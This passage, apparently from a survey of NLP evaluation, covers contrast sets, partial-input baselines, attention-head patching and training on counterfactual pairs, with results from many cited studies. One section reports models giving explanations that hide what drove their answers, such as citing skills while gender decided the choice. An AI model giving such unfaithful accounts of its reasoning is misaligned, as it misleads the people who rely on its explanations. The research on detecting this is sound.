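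The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not noticeably reduce the damage. Akimitsu divided the models by how they behaved by default:

| Models | Number | Without passage (%) | With passage (%) | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
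| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the groups' losses in percentage points are too similar to distinguish statistically. That conclusion looks too strong given the last column, which is calculated from the published accuracies. Models that reason by default lost about one in six of their correct answers, while models without a reasoning mode lost almost one in three. The groups also contain different models, so switching reasoning on and off in the same model would isolate its effect better than either comparison does.

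These edits don't change the correct answer, so the study measures distraction and can't show whether a model would notice a change that did affect it. Akimitsu doesn't report how often models solved both versions of a problem, but the average can't exceed 55.1% even for the models that reason by default. The study also didn't test plainly harmless passages of the same length, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the misleading content.

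The average understates the loss on problems that the models could otherwise solve. In about a fifth of the combinations of model and problem, the model never found the right answer even without the passage, so adding the passage could not lower its score. Leaving these out raises the average loss to 17.1 points. The models' difficulty ratings also gave little sign of this effect. When Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty without solving it, they rated the versions with the passage slightly easier, although that difference could be due to chance.

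## What do failed and passed pairs reveal about shortcuts?

Suppose a ferry leaves at 9:15, and a model says the bus reaches the pier before then, whether the context gives the bus's arrival time as 9:05 or 9:25. Changing the arrival time should have changed the answer, but it didn't. A shortcut that ignores the arrival time would produce this result.

Several shortcuts could explain this. The text that both versions share may prompt a "yes", perhaps because passages that mention a bus and a ferry together usually describe a working connection. The model may say "yes" to most questions by default. If the passage were published and described a real place, the model might also give the original answer from memory, as some models did when researchers deleted a date from a passage.

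Rewording the question can separate a default answer from the influence of the shared text. Asking "Does the bus reach the pier after the ferry leaves?" reverses both correct answers. A model that defaults to "yes" still answers "yes" to both versions, while a model that assumes the connection works now answers "no" to both. Results over many pairs also help separate the two. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions of most code pairs and rarely cleared both, which suggests a strong general tendency to report flaws.

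A reversed pair needs a different explanation, because the model did change its answer. If it answers "no" for 9:05 and "yes" for 9:25, it may have responded to the new time but confused "before" with "after", or its answers may vary at random. The answer key could also be wrong.

Random variation can also produce same-answer failures. Suppose a model uses no shortcut and has an 80% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the other. It would get exactly one version right in 32% of yes/no pairs, which means giving the same answer to both, and neither right in 4%. The table lists the main explanations and a check for each.

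| Explanation | Failure it can produce | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text decides the answer | Same answer | Change the shared text but keep the decisive fact. The answer moves. |
| Default answer | Same answer | Reword the question so that the correct answers swap. The model's answers stay the same. |
| Memory of the original | Same answer | Ask without the passage, or replace real names with invented ones. |
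| Missing knowledge | Mostly same answer | Ask for the missing fact in a separate question. |
| Altered half is harder | Mostly same answer | Compare with people's scores, and with an equally hard edit that preserves the answer. |
| Misread edit | Either | Ask the model to state the fact that changed. |
| Random variation | Either | Ask each version many times. The failure comes and goes. |
| Ambiguity or a wrong answer key | Either | Ask people who don't know the intended answers. They disagree, or make the same "error". |

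Missing knowledge is easy to mistake for a shortcut. A model that hasn't learned how weak styrofoam is may get the steel version of a Winograd pair right and the styrofoam version wrong, even if it uses the full context of both sentences. Asking it directly which material is stronger would show whether it lacks that knowledge.

### Tests with part of the input missing

A partial-input test removes something the model should need, such as the passage or the question, and measures how often the model is still right. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers delete the same part from every training and test item and train a new model on what is left.

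Studies of shortcuts often use SNLI, which tests whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, on the hypotheses alone. It was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a version that was also given the premises. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%, so the hypotheses contain many cues to the answer.

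But the model that scored 70.1% had nothing except those cues to learn from. A model that trains on both sentences could learn to compare them instead. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. (NLI, or natural language inference, is the general name for tasks like SNLI.)

Researchers picked items that simple models were likely to get right by using cues, then edited each premise to change the correct answer. In one original premise, a little girl walks an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

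RoBERTa, trained on full SNLI items, got about 73% of 300 edited items right. It got about 75% right on another 300 from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. It therefore used the context in most cases, even though versions trained without the context had reached 70% and 65% on the two tasks' ordinary tests.

The result does not rule out shortcuts. RoBERTa's accuracy was 91% on ordinary SNLI items but much lower on the edited ones, and only 42% when the edit changed the answer from "neither" to "follows". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success with partial input should be a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but that only testing the full model can show whether it does.

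#### Swapping the context instead of deleting it

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is hard to interpret the full model's answer to an item with the premise deleted. The model never saw such incomplete items in training, so a strange answer might reflect only the unfamiliar format and not how the model treats normal items.

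One test replaces the premise with one from an unrelated item. If the hypothesis is about men shuffling around and the new premise is "The dog barked", the correct answer should become "neither". The test uses only items to which the model did not originally answer "neither", and measures how often its answer changes. In a manual check of 50 swaps from each of ten datasets, the model's old answer had become wrong in 92% to 100% of cases.

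Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on partial input varied with the task and the data, a less reassuring result than Srikanth and Rudinger's. When GPT-3's prompt contained more worked examples, its accuracy on the ordinary test rose, but it became less likely to react to a swapped context. A model can therefore become more accurate while using the context less.

However, an unrelated context is much easier to detect than a minimal edit. A model could pass the swap test by checking only whether the two texts share a topic, and still miss the difference between 9:05 and 9:25. Passing therefore shows that the model uses the context to some extent, but not that it picks up such details.

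#### When the partial-input test fails

A test may contain shortcuts even if a model can't answer from part of the input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis in an artificial version of SNLI. The answer can be identified from the two words together, but not even partly from one alone. A model given both sentences can therefore get everything right without understanding either. In a more extreme version that contains only the code words, a model given just one of them can only guess.

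They then looked for a similar pattern in the real data by giving the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model could now solve 15% of the items that had seemed to require the whole premise. One such item has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". People would see no contradiction between the two, but in the training data, children mentioned near the word "camera" are usually smiling for a photo.

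#### Answering from the choices alone

In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the model sees the answer options but not the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried this with 12 models on three tests. GPT-5 chose the right option 55.7% of the time on ARC, a school science test where guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

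The models' written reasoning suggests that some of these successes came from crude cues. One hidden question asked what could demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Given only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

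In other cases, the models inferred the missing question and then answered it. When a model guessed at the question on ARC, the guess matched the real one in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. Inferring a missing question takes knowledge and some skill, so it is odd to call it a shortcut in the same sense as choosing the non-kitchen item.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic check. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if at least two of three strong models choose the right option without seeing the question, and the question they infer differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models across 12 tests.

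The 6% may be too low, because a model that has seen a test in training could recall the question from its options. The same check found 47% of TruthfulQA items online. The 2025 study found no guessed question that matched the original word for word, but a model can remember a question without reproducing it exactly. So the stricter count leaves out some items that models may have answered from memory, and a test of knowledge or reasoning should exclude those items too.

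### People and models on everyday pairs

People also fail pairs, which complicates the usual diagnosis. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. The 433 questions, each with two possible answers, covered 11 categories, such as whether an action changes an object or where something is after a person turns around.

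| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% |
| People | 71% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 61% |

Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, had the lowest accuracy of these four models, but its errors were the most like people's. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of category and question format.

One answer-changing pair begins "The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove." People and models usually say, correctly, that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both often still choose "warmer". This is a same-answer failure, and the obvious explanation is that "soup" and "turns on the stove" suggest warmth wherever the soup is.

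An edit that didn't change the correct answer had an even larger effect. With coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly said that it gets colder when Ali turns on the stove, but under 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. Almost everyone chose "warmer" for the stew, whereas guessing would have been right half the time.

Studdiford and Lupyan checked whether inattention could explain such errors by later repeating the questions that a second group of people had got wrong. People's results on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, so the errors were too stable to be mostly guesses. People also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

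Ambiguity is harder to rule out. People expect the details of a story to matter, so they may assume that Ali turns on the stove to heat the stew and will move it there. Fewer people would assume this about coffee. On this reading, people who answered "warmer" understood where the stew was but expected Ali to move it. People also aren't told that the stew is hot to begin with.

#### Swapping and disabling parts of the model

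Researchers can't directly inspect a person's reasoning to see which explanation is right, but they can alter a language model while it runs. Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads, small components that carry information from some words in a text to others. They wanted to know which heads respond to the particular objects in a scenario and which respond to the relation that determines the answer.

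Each question has three variants that change only the content and three that change the structure. If the original is "The painting is North of Ali", a content variant replaces the painting with a vase, which leaves the correct answer the same. A structural variant replaces "North" with "South", which changes the correct answer.

They then ran the model on a variant, recorded the output of one head, and inserted that output into the same head while the model processed the original question. Let $LD$ be the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. The effect of the swap is

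$$\Delta = LD(\text{original}) - LD(\text{original, with the head's output from the variant})$$

A head is content-sensitive if, on average, outputs from content variants have a large effect and outputs from structural variants have little. It is structure-sensitive if the reverse is true. Studdiford and Lupyan ranked all the heads by the difference between the two averages.

Next, they disabled the top-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero. Disabling content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Disabling structure-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than disabling the same number of random heads. Results combined from 15 open models showed the same pattern. Disabling heads tests whether a model uses the information those heads carry, whereas the probes on code pairs had shown only that information about a fix was present in the model.

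#### Pattern matching or uneven ability?

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns. On this account, the whole situation, including its particular objects, calls up an answer. Stew on a lit stove is such a familiar pattern that the words "stew" and "stove" can override "table". Studdiford and Lupyan consider pattern matching a sensible way to handle everyday problems, where details often matter, rather than a failure to reason.

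A rival account holds that people and models have a general understanding of cause and effect but don't always apply it. Firestone has argued this about people, and Hu and Frank have argued it about language models. Some of the study's results fit this account well. People were highly accurate when they read that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove and had to say where the soup was. The models contain structure-sensitive heads. People can also recognise their mistakes when they stop to think.

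The consistency of the errors rules out random lapses, but it doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because an ability that depends on familiar cues can fail as predictably as a stored pattern. If coffee prompts people to apply their general understanding and stew doesn't, the same people would make the same mistakes again, and a model trained on human writing might well make them too.

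The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence, but its main measure is biased. It tracks how closely the model's results follow people's from question to question. Many of the differences between questions come from content, so one would expect heads that respond to content to matter most. The study also didn't search for structure in the models' other main components, so the general understanding might lie outside the heads that the researchers disabled.

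The resemblance between people and models was also weaker in the cleanest comparison, a further set of 96 questions in which only the object changed within each scenario. Gemma's results correlated with people's at 0.40, which is well above zero but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Studdiford and Lupyan also could not inspect the best models, which made fewer of the human errors. Their account is most convincing for the smaller open models, and mainly as an explanation of why these models make mistakes like people's.

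Reminding a model to keep track of where each object is would help to separate the two accounts. If the reminder corrected its answers for stew, soup and objects that rarely appeared in such stories during training, the model probably had the general ability already. If the reminder helped only with familiar objects, pattern matching would be the better explanation.

### Why passing is weaker evidence

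Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing a set can reveal that a model doesn't follow the correct rule around an item. Passing can't confirm that the model follows the rule, because nobody can write and label every possible edit. The score is at best an upper limit on how well the model follows the rule near that item.

A model can pass the ferry pair with a wrong rule, such as comparing only the minutes. The ferry leaves at 9:15, so a bus arriving at 9:05 gets a "yes" because 5 is less than 15, and a bus arriving at 9:25 gets a "no". The model also passes the control in which the bus arrives at 9:03. It fails only when an edit changes the hour, for example when the bus arrives at 8:50 and the model answers "no" because 50 is more than 15.

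Passing many similar pairs can rule out guessing without revealing that a model uses a bad rule. Someone who guesses on yes/no pairs has a 25% chance of passing each one, so the chance of passing ten in a row is about one in a million. But the model that compares minutes would pass all ten if every bus arrived between 9:00 and 9:59. More pairs would expose its rule only if some included times in different hours for which comparing minutes gives the wrong answer.

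Both halves of a pair may also contain cues. In the artificial data by Feng and colleagues, changing the code word in the premise changes the correct answer, so a model that uses only the code words passes every pair. In real tests, the edited word may be the cue, and one way to check is to remove the rest of the sentence, as in the Winograd controls.

A model can also pass a pair from memory, since both halves and their answers may have been in its training data if the pair was public. Asking the question without the passage doesn't catch this, because the model may need the passage to match the question to the right memorised answer. New pairs with the same structure but different names and numbers are a better check.

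A passed pair still excludes every rule that gives both versions the same answer, and a varied set of edits that target particular shortcuts excludes more. But passing shows only that the model avoided those shortcuts on those items. The number of shortcuts that nobody thought to test remains unknown.

### When the answer survives but the reasoning doesn't

Reading the model's reasoning can reveal more about a passed pair. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) compared answers and reasoning across edits to logic problems. They translated each problem into formal logic and changed one operator at a time. For example, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" could become "to the left of the yellow book". A solver program then calculated whether the problem's answer had changed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the edited statement in English.

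The main experiment included only edits that preserved the answer, with one to several edits per problem. Accuracy hardly changed. For instance, the small model Qwen3-4B stayed between 82% and 85% on AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from American law school admission tests.

Part of this stability comes from how accuracy was calculated. If a problem had no valid third edit, the model's answer to the original was counted again. Only 26 of the 230 AR-LSAT problems had a third edit, so failing all 26 would have lowered the model's accuracy by at most about 11 points.

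Individual answers were less stable than average accuracy. After the first edit, Qwen3-4B's answers to 18 of the 98 edited problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The published accuracies imply that 11 became wrong and 7 became right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. Some of the changes may be random variation, and counting how many answers change when the model repeats the unedited problems would help estimate how much.

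Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the reasoning on the 24 AR-LSAT problems that allowed the most edits. The table compares, in per cent, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the whole set with Gemini's judgements of those 24.

| Edits | Accuracy, all 230 | Uses only the given facts | Steps follow logically | No necessary step missing | Reasoning supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 87.5 |
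| 1 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 70.8 | 62.5 |

After three edits, the share of answers that the reasoning supported fell by 25 points, although accuracy on the whole set fell by only about one point. Thatikonda and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

The contrast shrinks when both figures come from the same problems. On the 24 problems that Gemini judged, correct answers fell from 21 to 18 after the edits, while answers supported by the reasoning fell from 21 to 15. So at least three of the 18 correct answers lacked support. This is a warning sign, but it is based on a handful of problems and a single language model's judgement. Thatikonda and colleagues describe these judgements as estimates that need further validation.

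#### Did the models fall back on the original answer?

A model that had memorised the original problem would also keep its answer steady. Thatikonda and colleagues therefore compared edits that changed the correct answer with single edits that preserved it. On FOLIO, a set of problems in formal logic, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 22.7 points when the answer changed and by 0.1 when it didn't. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, lost 23.3 points in the first case and gained 3.6 in the second.

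This could mean that the models were repeating remembered answers, or that the altered problems were harder. To separate the two, the researchers counted how often a model gave the original answer to the altered problem. Qwen3-4B did so in 15.9% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 27.5%. The researchers treated a rate above 10% as a sign of retention. Qwen3-4B's rate was not significantly above 10%, and they attributed its fall to the difficulty of the altered problems.

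The threshold is low for a test with three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), because a model that guessed would repeat the original answer about a third of the time. The share of a model's errors that repeat the original answer is more informative. If errors fell evenly on the two wrong options, that share would be about half. If Qwen3-4B started near its usual 88% accuracy on these problems, it ended near 65%, and a little under half of its errors repeated the original answer. The same rough calculation for Gemma gives about two thirds, which hints at some bias towards the original answer.

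#### Can written reasoning be trusted?

A model's account of how it reached an answer may be wrong, so reading the reasoning has limits too. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses edits to test the explanations themselves. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time.

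The explanations cited the candidates' traits or skills in more than 80% of runs and their ages in more than 60%, but never their gender. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, and only comparing the two versions reveals that gender affected the choice.

The example also shows why repeated runs matter. If someone had asked about each version only once, there would have been about a 40% chance of getting the same candidate both times, in which case the swap would have seemed to make no difference.

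Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each fact in a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason. The more closely these two correlate across the facts, the more faithful the explanations. They found misleading explanations from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, including medical answers that misrepresented which evidence had influenced the model.

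## Does training on pairs remove shortcuts?

If a model ignores the words that settle an answer, one remedy is to train it on pairs in which only those words differ. In principle, this makes every cue that the two halves share useless. Suppose a model looks only at the shared text of a yes/no pair, so it gives "yes" the same probability $p$ both times. Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For this pair, the total penalty is

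$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, a coin flip. To do better, the model has to use something that differs between the halves.

A model trained on pairs may still learn shortcuts from the differences between paired contexts, because editors' habits can leave cues in training pairs just as they can in a test. Editing in both directions stops traces of editing from predicting the answer, but the model can still learn to rely on words the editors often use, such as "not".

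Training on pairs can lead a model to ignore good evidence as well as shortcuts. Suppose an editor makes a positive film review negative by changing only the star rating and the closing verdict. The remarks about the plot now appear in both a positive and a negative review, so the model learns from this pair to treat those remarks as irrelevant, even though they are a reasonable guide to the reviewer's opinion.

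### Counterfactually augmented data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit about 2,500 film reviews to reverse their verdicts, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Counterfactually augmented data combines the original items with versions edited in this way.

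The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network after training on different reviews. The last column gives the pair scores that are possible under the limits derived earlier. All figures are percentages.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews | Possible pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 35.0–55.7 |
| Edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 51.6–62.5 |
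| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 | 73.7–81.7 |

Training on both the original and edited reviews raised the pair score by at least 18 points compared with training on the originals alone. But the network trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, so the edited reviews had misleading patterns of their own.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited premises and hypotheses from SNLI. A network given only the hypotheses classified about 69% of the original items correctly. After training on hypotheses from the combined original and edited data, it did little better than guessing, so the edits had removed most of the cues in the hypotheses.

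These tests use reviews and sentences from the same sources, edited by the same group of workers. Results on text from elsewhere are mixed. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) trained models on SNLI items and tested them on MNLI, which has the same task but uses other kinds of text. Adding the edited items raised BERT's accuracy from 54.3% to 63.5% and RoBERTa's from 67.9% to 71.0%. An older type of network stayed near the 33% expected from guessing.

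More data could explain such gains, because the SNLI set by Kaushik and colleagues has four edited items for every original. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested this by adding a similar number of ordinary items instead, which helped just as much. The improvement correlated with a greater variety of word sequences in the training data. The edited items also made some models worse on challenge examples, which researchers design to be difficult for models.

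Later results with machine-written edits are more positive. *CATfOOD* (2023) added them to the reading test SQuAD and beat the other training methods it compared on five of six tests from other sources. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that freer rewrites of film reviews helped more on unfamiliar text than minimal edits did. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, describes a procedure that prohibits any edit not needed to change the answer. This rule suits tests, where a small edit shows what the model reacted to. In training, a freer rewrite changes more of the words that bear on the answer, so the model is less likely to learn to rely on only a few of them.

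### Training on both halves together

Adding edited items to a training set gives the model no information about which items are paired. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel call pairs of original and edited items an overlooked training signal and add a training objective that uses them.

*Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Dasigi and colleagues, 2021) trains models by comparing scores across closely related questions and answers. When a model writes its answers, ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer relative to every other possible string of words. The model can improve by learning that the answer to the trophy question is either "the trophy" or "the suitcase", without learning which. Comparing only the answers within a pair prevents the model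 from improving this way.

Let $s(x, y)$ be the model's score for answer $y$ to version $x$, and let the correct answers to $x_1$ and $x_2$ be $y_1$ and $y_2$. A simple version of the extra loss for $x_1$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x_1, y_1)}}{e^{s(x_1, y_1)} + e^{s(x_1, y_2)}}$$

The loss is small only if the model clearly prefers $y_1$ to the answer that would be right for the other version. A similar term can compare the two versions while keeping the answer fixed. Training adds these terms to the ordinary loss.

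Johnson and Marasović list results for the language model T5 on 844 groups of questions from the reading test ROPES. Unlikelihood training, a simpler alternative, directly lowers the probability of wrong answers. The last two columns can be calculated from the published figures if each group has two questions, as Johnson and Marasović assume.

| Training loss | Accuracy (%) | Both right (%) | One right (%) | None right (%) |
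|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7 | 52.1 | 27.2 | 20.7 |
| With unlikelihood training | 68.3 | 55.6 | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| With comparison inside groups | 76.6 | 64.7 | 23.8 | 11.5 |

Comparing answers inside groups raised the pair score by 12.6 points. Most of this came from a fall in pairs with no right answers, while pairs with one right answer became only slightly less common. The new loss therefore did more than stop the model from repeating an answer. (The abstract of the published paper mentions accuracy gains of up to 9 points, a little less than the 10.9 in this table.)

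The same idea hardly helped on CondaQA, the test of negation. Johnson and Marasović tried several weightings of the two losses with two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2. The best weighting raised the larger model's pair score from 56.1% to 58.7% for edits to the scope of a negation, and from 60.7% to 63.8% for edits that removed the negation. The published percentages all fit a test of 196 pairs, so these gains amount to five and six pairs. Gains this small could easily be due to chance, especially when they come from the best of several settings.

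### True pairs and mismatched examples

PFaithBench, the benchmark in which models should decline to answer once the decisive fact is gone, comes with a training experiment that shows how a shortcut can form. Zhang and colleagues trained four small models by reinforcement learning. A model writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards are:

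| Reply | Passage with the fact | Passage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

Suppose half the passages contain the fact, and a model answers a share $c$ of those correctly when it tries. If it answers every question, its average reward is $(c-1)/2$, which is never above zero. If it always declines, its average reward is zero. If it answers only when the fact is present, its average reward is $(c+1)/2$, or 0.9 when $c$ is 0.8. With true pairs, a model can get this last reward only by finding some difference between the two versions.

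Zhang and colleagues compared true pairs with the two mismatched sets mentioned earlier. One set combined answerable questions that need several facts (multi-hop) with unanswerable ones that need only one (single-hop), and the other did the reverse. In both sets, a model can earn the full $(c+1)/2$ by recognising whether a question is single-hop or multi-hop, without checking whether a needed fact is missing.

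The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. "Declines" is the share of questions to which the model replied "I don't know", first with the fact present and then with it missing.

| Training examples | Multi-hop pair score | Multi-hop declines | Single-hop pair score | Single-hop declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 6.5 / 43.4 | 39.5 | 6.0 / 54.6 |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 27.4 | 2.6 / 36.6 | 31.5 | 61.7 / 98.6 |
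| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 0.0 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 14.7 | 1.0 / 16.8 |
| True pairs from both | 61.0 | 10.6 / 81.9 | 75.3 | 7.7 / 86.4 |

The pair score of zero is the clearest sign of a shortcut, because the model declined almost all multi-hop questions whether or not the passages contained the answer. When the two question types swapped roles in training, its behaviour swapped too, which would not have happened if it had learned to look for missing facts.

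The model didn't always rely entirely on the shortcut. After training on answerable multi-hop and unanswerable single-hop questions, it still declined far more single-hop questions when the fact was missing than when it was present. Qwen3-4B was less susceptible to the shortcut. Its multi-hop pair score rose from 32.9% to 45.5% with one mismatched training set and 47.3% with the other, compared with 60.5% with true pairs.

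The experiment doesn't show whether training needs both versions of the same question. A control could use answerable and unanswerable examples of each question type, but never two versions of one question. Question type would also stop predicting the right reply in this control, so comparing the results would show how much the pairing itself adds.

The mix of answerable and unanswerable examples also matters. The pair score fell to zero when Zhang and colleagues trained only on unanswerable examples. When they trained only on answerable ones, both Llama models answered nearly every question, including those with the fact removed. Scores were best near an even mix. The pattern was similar with a different reward, which penalised a wrong answer as much as declining to answer when the fact was present.

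Training on true pairs also helped on two sets of passages from sources not used in training. Llama 3.1 8B's pair score rose from 45.1% to 76.0% on true passages from ConFiQA, and from 19.1% to 42.4% on those with invented facts. However, a language model had removed or blurred the fact in these passages, as it had in the single-hop training examples.

Even the true pairs may contain a shortcut. The correct response is "I don't know" for every altered passage and an answer for every original, so a model could learn to detect traces of the alteration. Adding control passages that the same language model rewrote without removing the decisive fact would test for this.

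### Changing a problem and changing it back

Pairs usually need an answer key for the altered version. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid this by having the model alter a problem itself and then undo the alteration. They call the method double counterfactual consistency. In one example, the model Phi-4 wrote everything in the table except the original problem:

| Step | Problem | Answer |
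|---|---|---|
| Original | A shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. How many are OLED? | 25 |
| Change | A promotion adds 5 smart TVs, but the total stays at 40. | 20 |
| Change back | The shop cancels the promotion. | 25 |

The model passes if its first and third answers match. Write $\hat{Y}$ for its answer to the original problem and $\hat{Y}'$ for its answer after changing the problem back. The score for one problem is

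$$\mathrm{DCC} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{Y} = \hat{Y}' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At test time, the model repeats the three steps until the first and third answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Agreement can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, even on the test questions, because measuring it doesn't require the correct answers.

Lin and colleagues report substantial gains on school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant information. The reward worked slightly better than repeated attempts. Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant information because the worked examples in the prompt hurt them, and giving them only instructions solved this. On altered programming problems, the method helped Llama models but made others worse. The method added little or nothing on the original mathematics problems, which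 Lin and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

The method is compared with asking the model once, with or without worked examples. But repeated attempts can help even when the problem stays the same, since an answer that a model gives twice is often more reliable. Comparing the method with having the model solve the unchanged problem twice, and try again until the answers agree, would show how much of the gain comes from altering the problem.

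Agreement is also a weak check. The method never verifies the middle answer, so a model passes if it ignores both changes and gives the same answer three times. On an ordinary answer-changing pair, this would count as a same-answer failure. The check can also reject a correct answer. Phi-4 correctly worked out that a tube contained 14 balls, then changed the total number of toys. When it restored the total, it also changed the number of stuffed animals. Its third answer was therefore 16 instead of 14, and the attempt failed.

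Using agreement as a reward makes this worse, because the model's first answer is still in its context when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues trained one small Llama model for longer than usual. In one problem, Randolph is 55 and Sydney is 50, and the answer is 0 unless Randolph is at least 63 years older than Sydney. The model wrongly answered 55, altered the problem, restated the alteration instead of undoing it, and answered 55 again. They recommend stopping training early. They also suggest running the three steps separately, which hides the first answer from the third step but takes more compute.

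### Training on code and on edited passages

Security fixes provide many pairs for training as well as testing. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) trained CodeBERT, a small model of programming code, on pairs of flawed and repaired functions from Linux. The model represents each function as a list of numbers, and training penalises the model when the lists for a flawed and a harmless function are too similar. The penalty is doubled when the harmless function is the repaired version of the flawed one. The model also learns to classify each function separately.

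On 432 test pairs, the pair score rose from 4.9% with ordinary training to 32.6% with Lu and colleagues' full method. When they left out the pairs of flawed and repaired functions but kept the other parts of the method, the score was 7.2%. It was 15.5% when they gave the model only the first 512 tokens of each function.

The gain was smaller on less familiar vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability can affect several functions, so some test pairs came from vulnerabilities that also appeared in training. The pair score was 37.3% on those pairs but 24.0% on pairs from unseen vulnerabilities. The score was 16.2% on 111 pairs from vulnerabilities published more than a year after the newest one in the main data.

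These later results look less favourable when reversed pairs are taken into account. The table includes SCL-CVD, which trains on comparisons between functions without using repairs, and DELTA, which uses them. The net scores are calculated from the published shares of correct and reversed pairs.

| Model | Test pairs: correct / reversed (%) | Net score | Later pairs: correct / reversed (%) | Net score |
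|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, ordinary training | 4.9 / 1.4 | 0.03 | 4.5 / 1.8 | 0.03 |
| SCL-CVD | 15.1 / 4.2 | 0.11 | 13.5 / 2.7 | 0.11 |
| DELTA | 20.6 / 6.0 | 0.15 | 12.6 / 1.8 | 0.11 |
| PatchCon | 32.6 / 12.0 | 0.21 | 16.2 / 10.8 | 0.05 |

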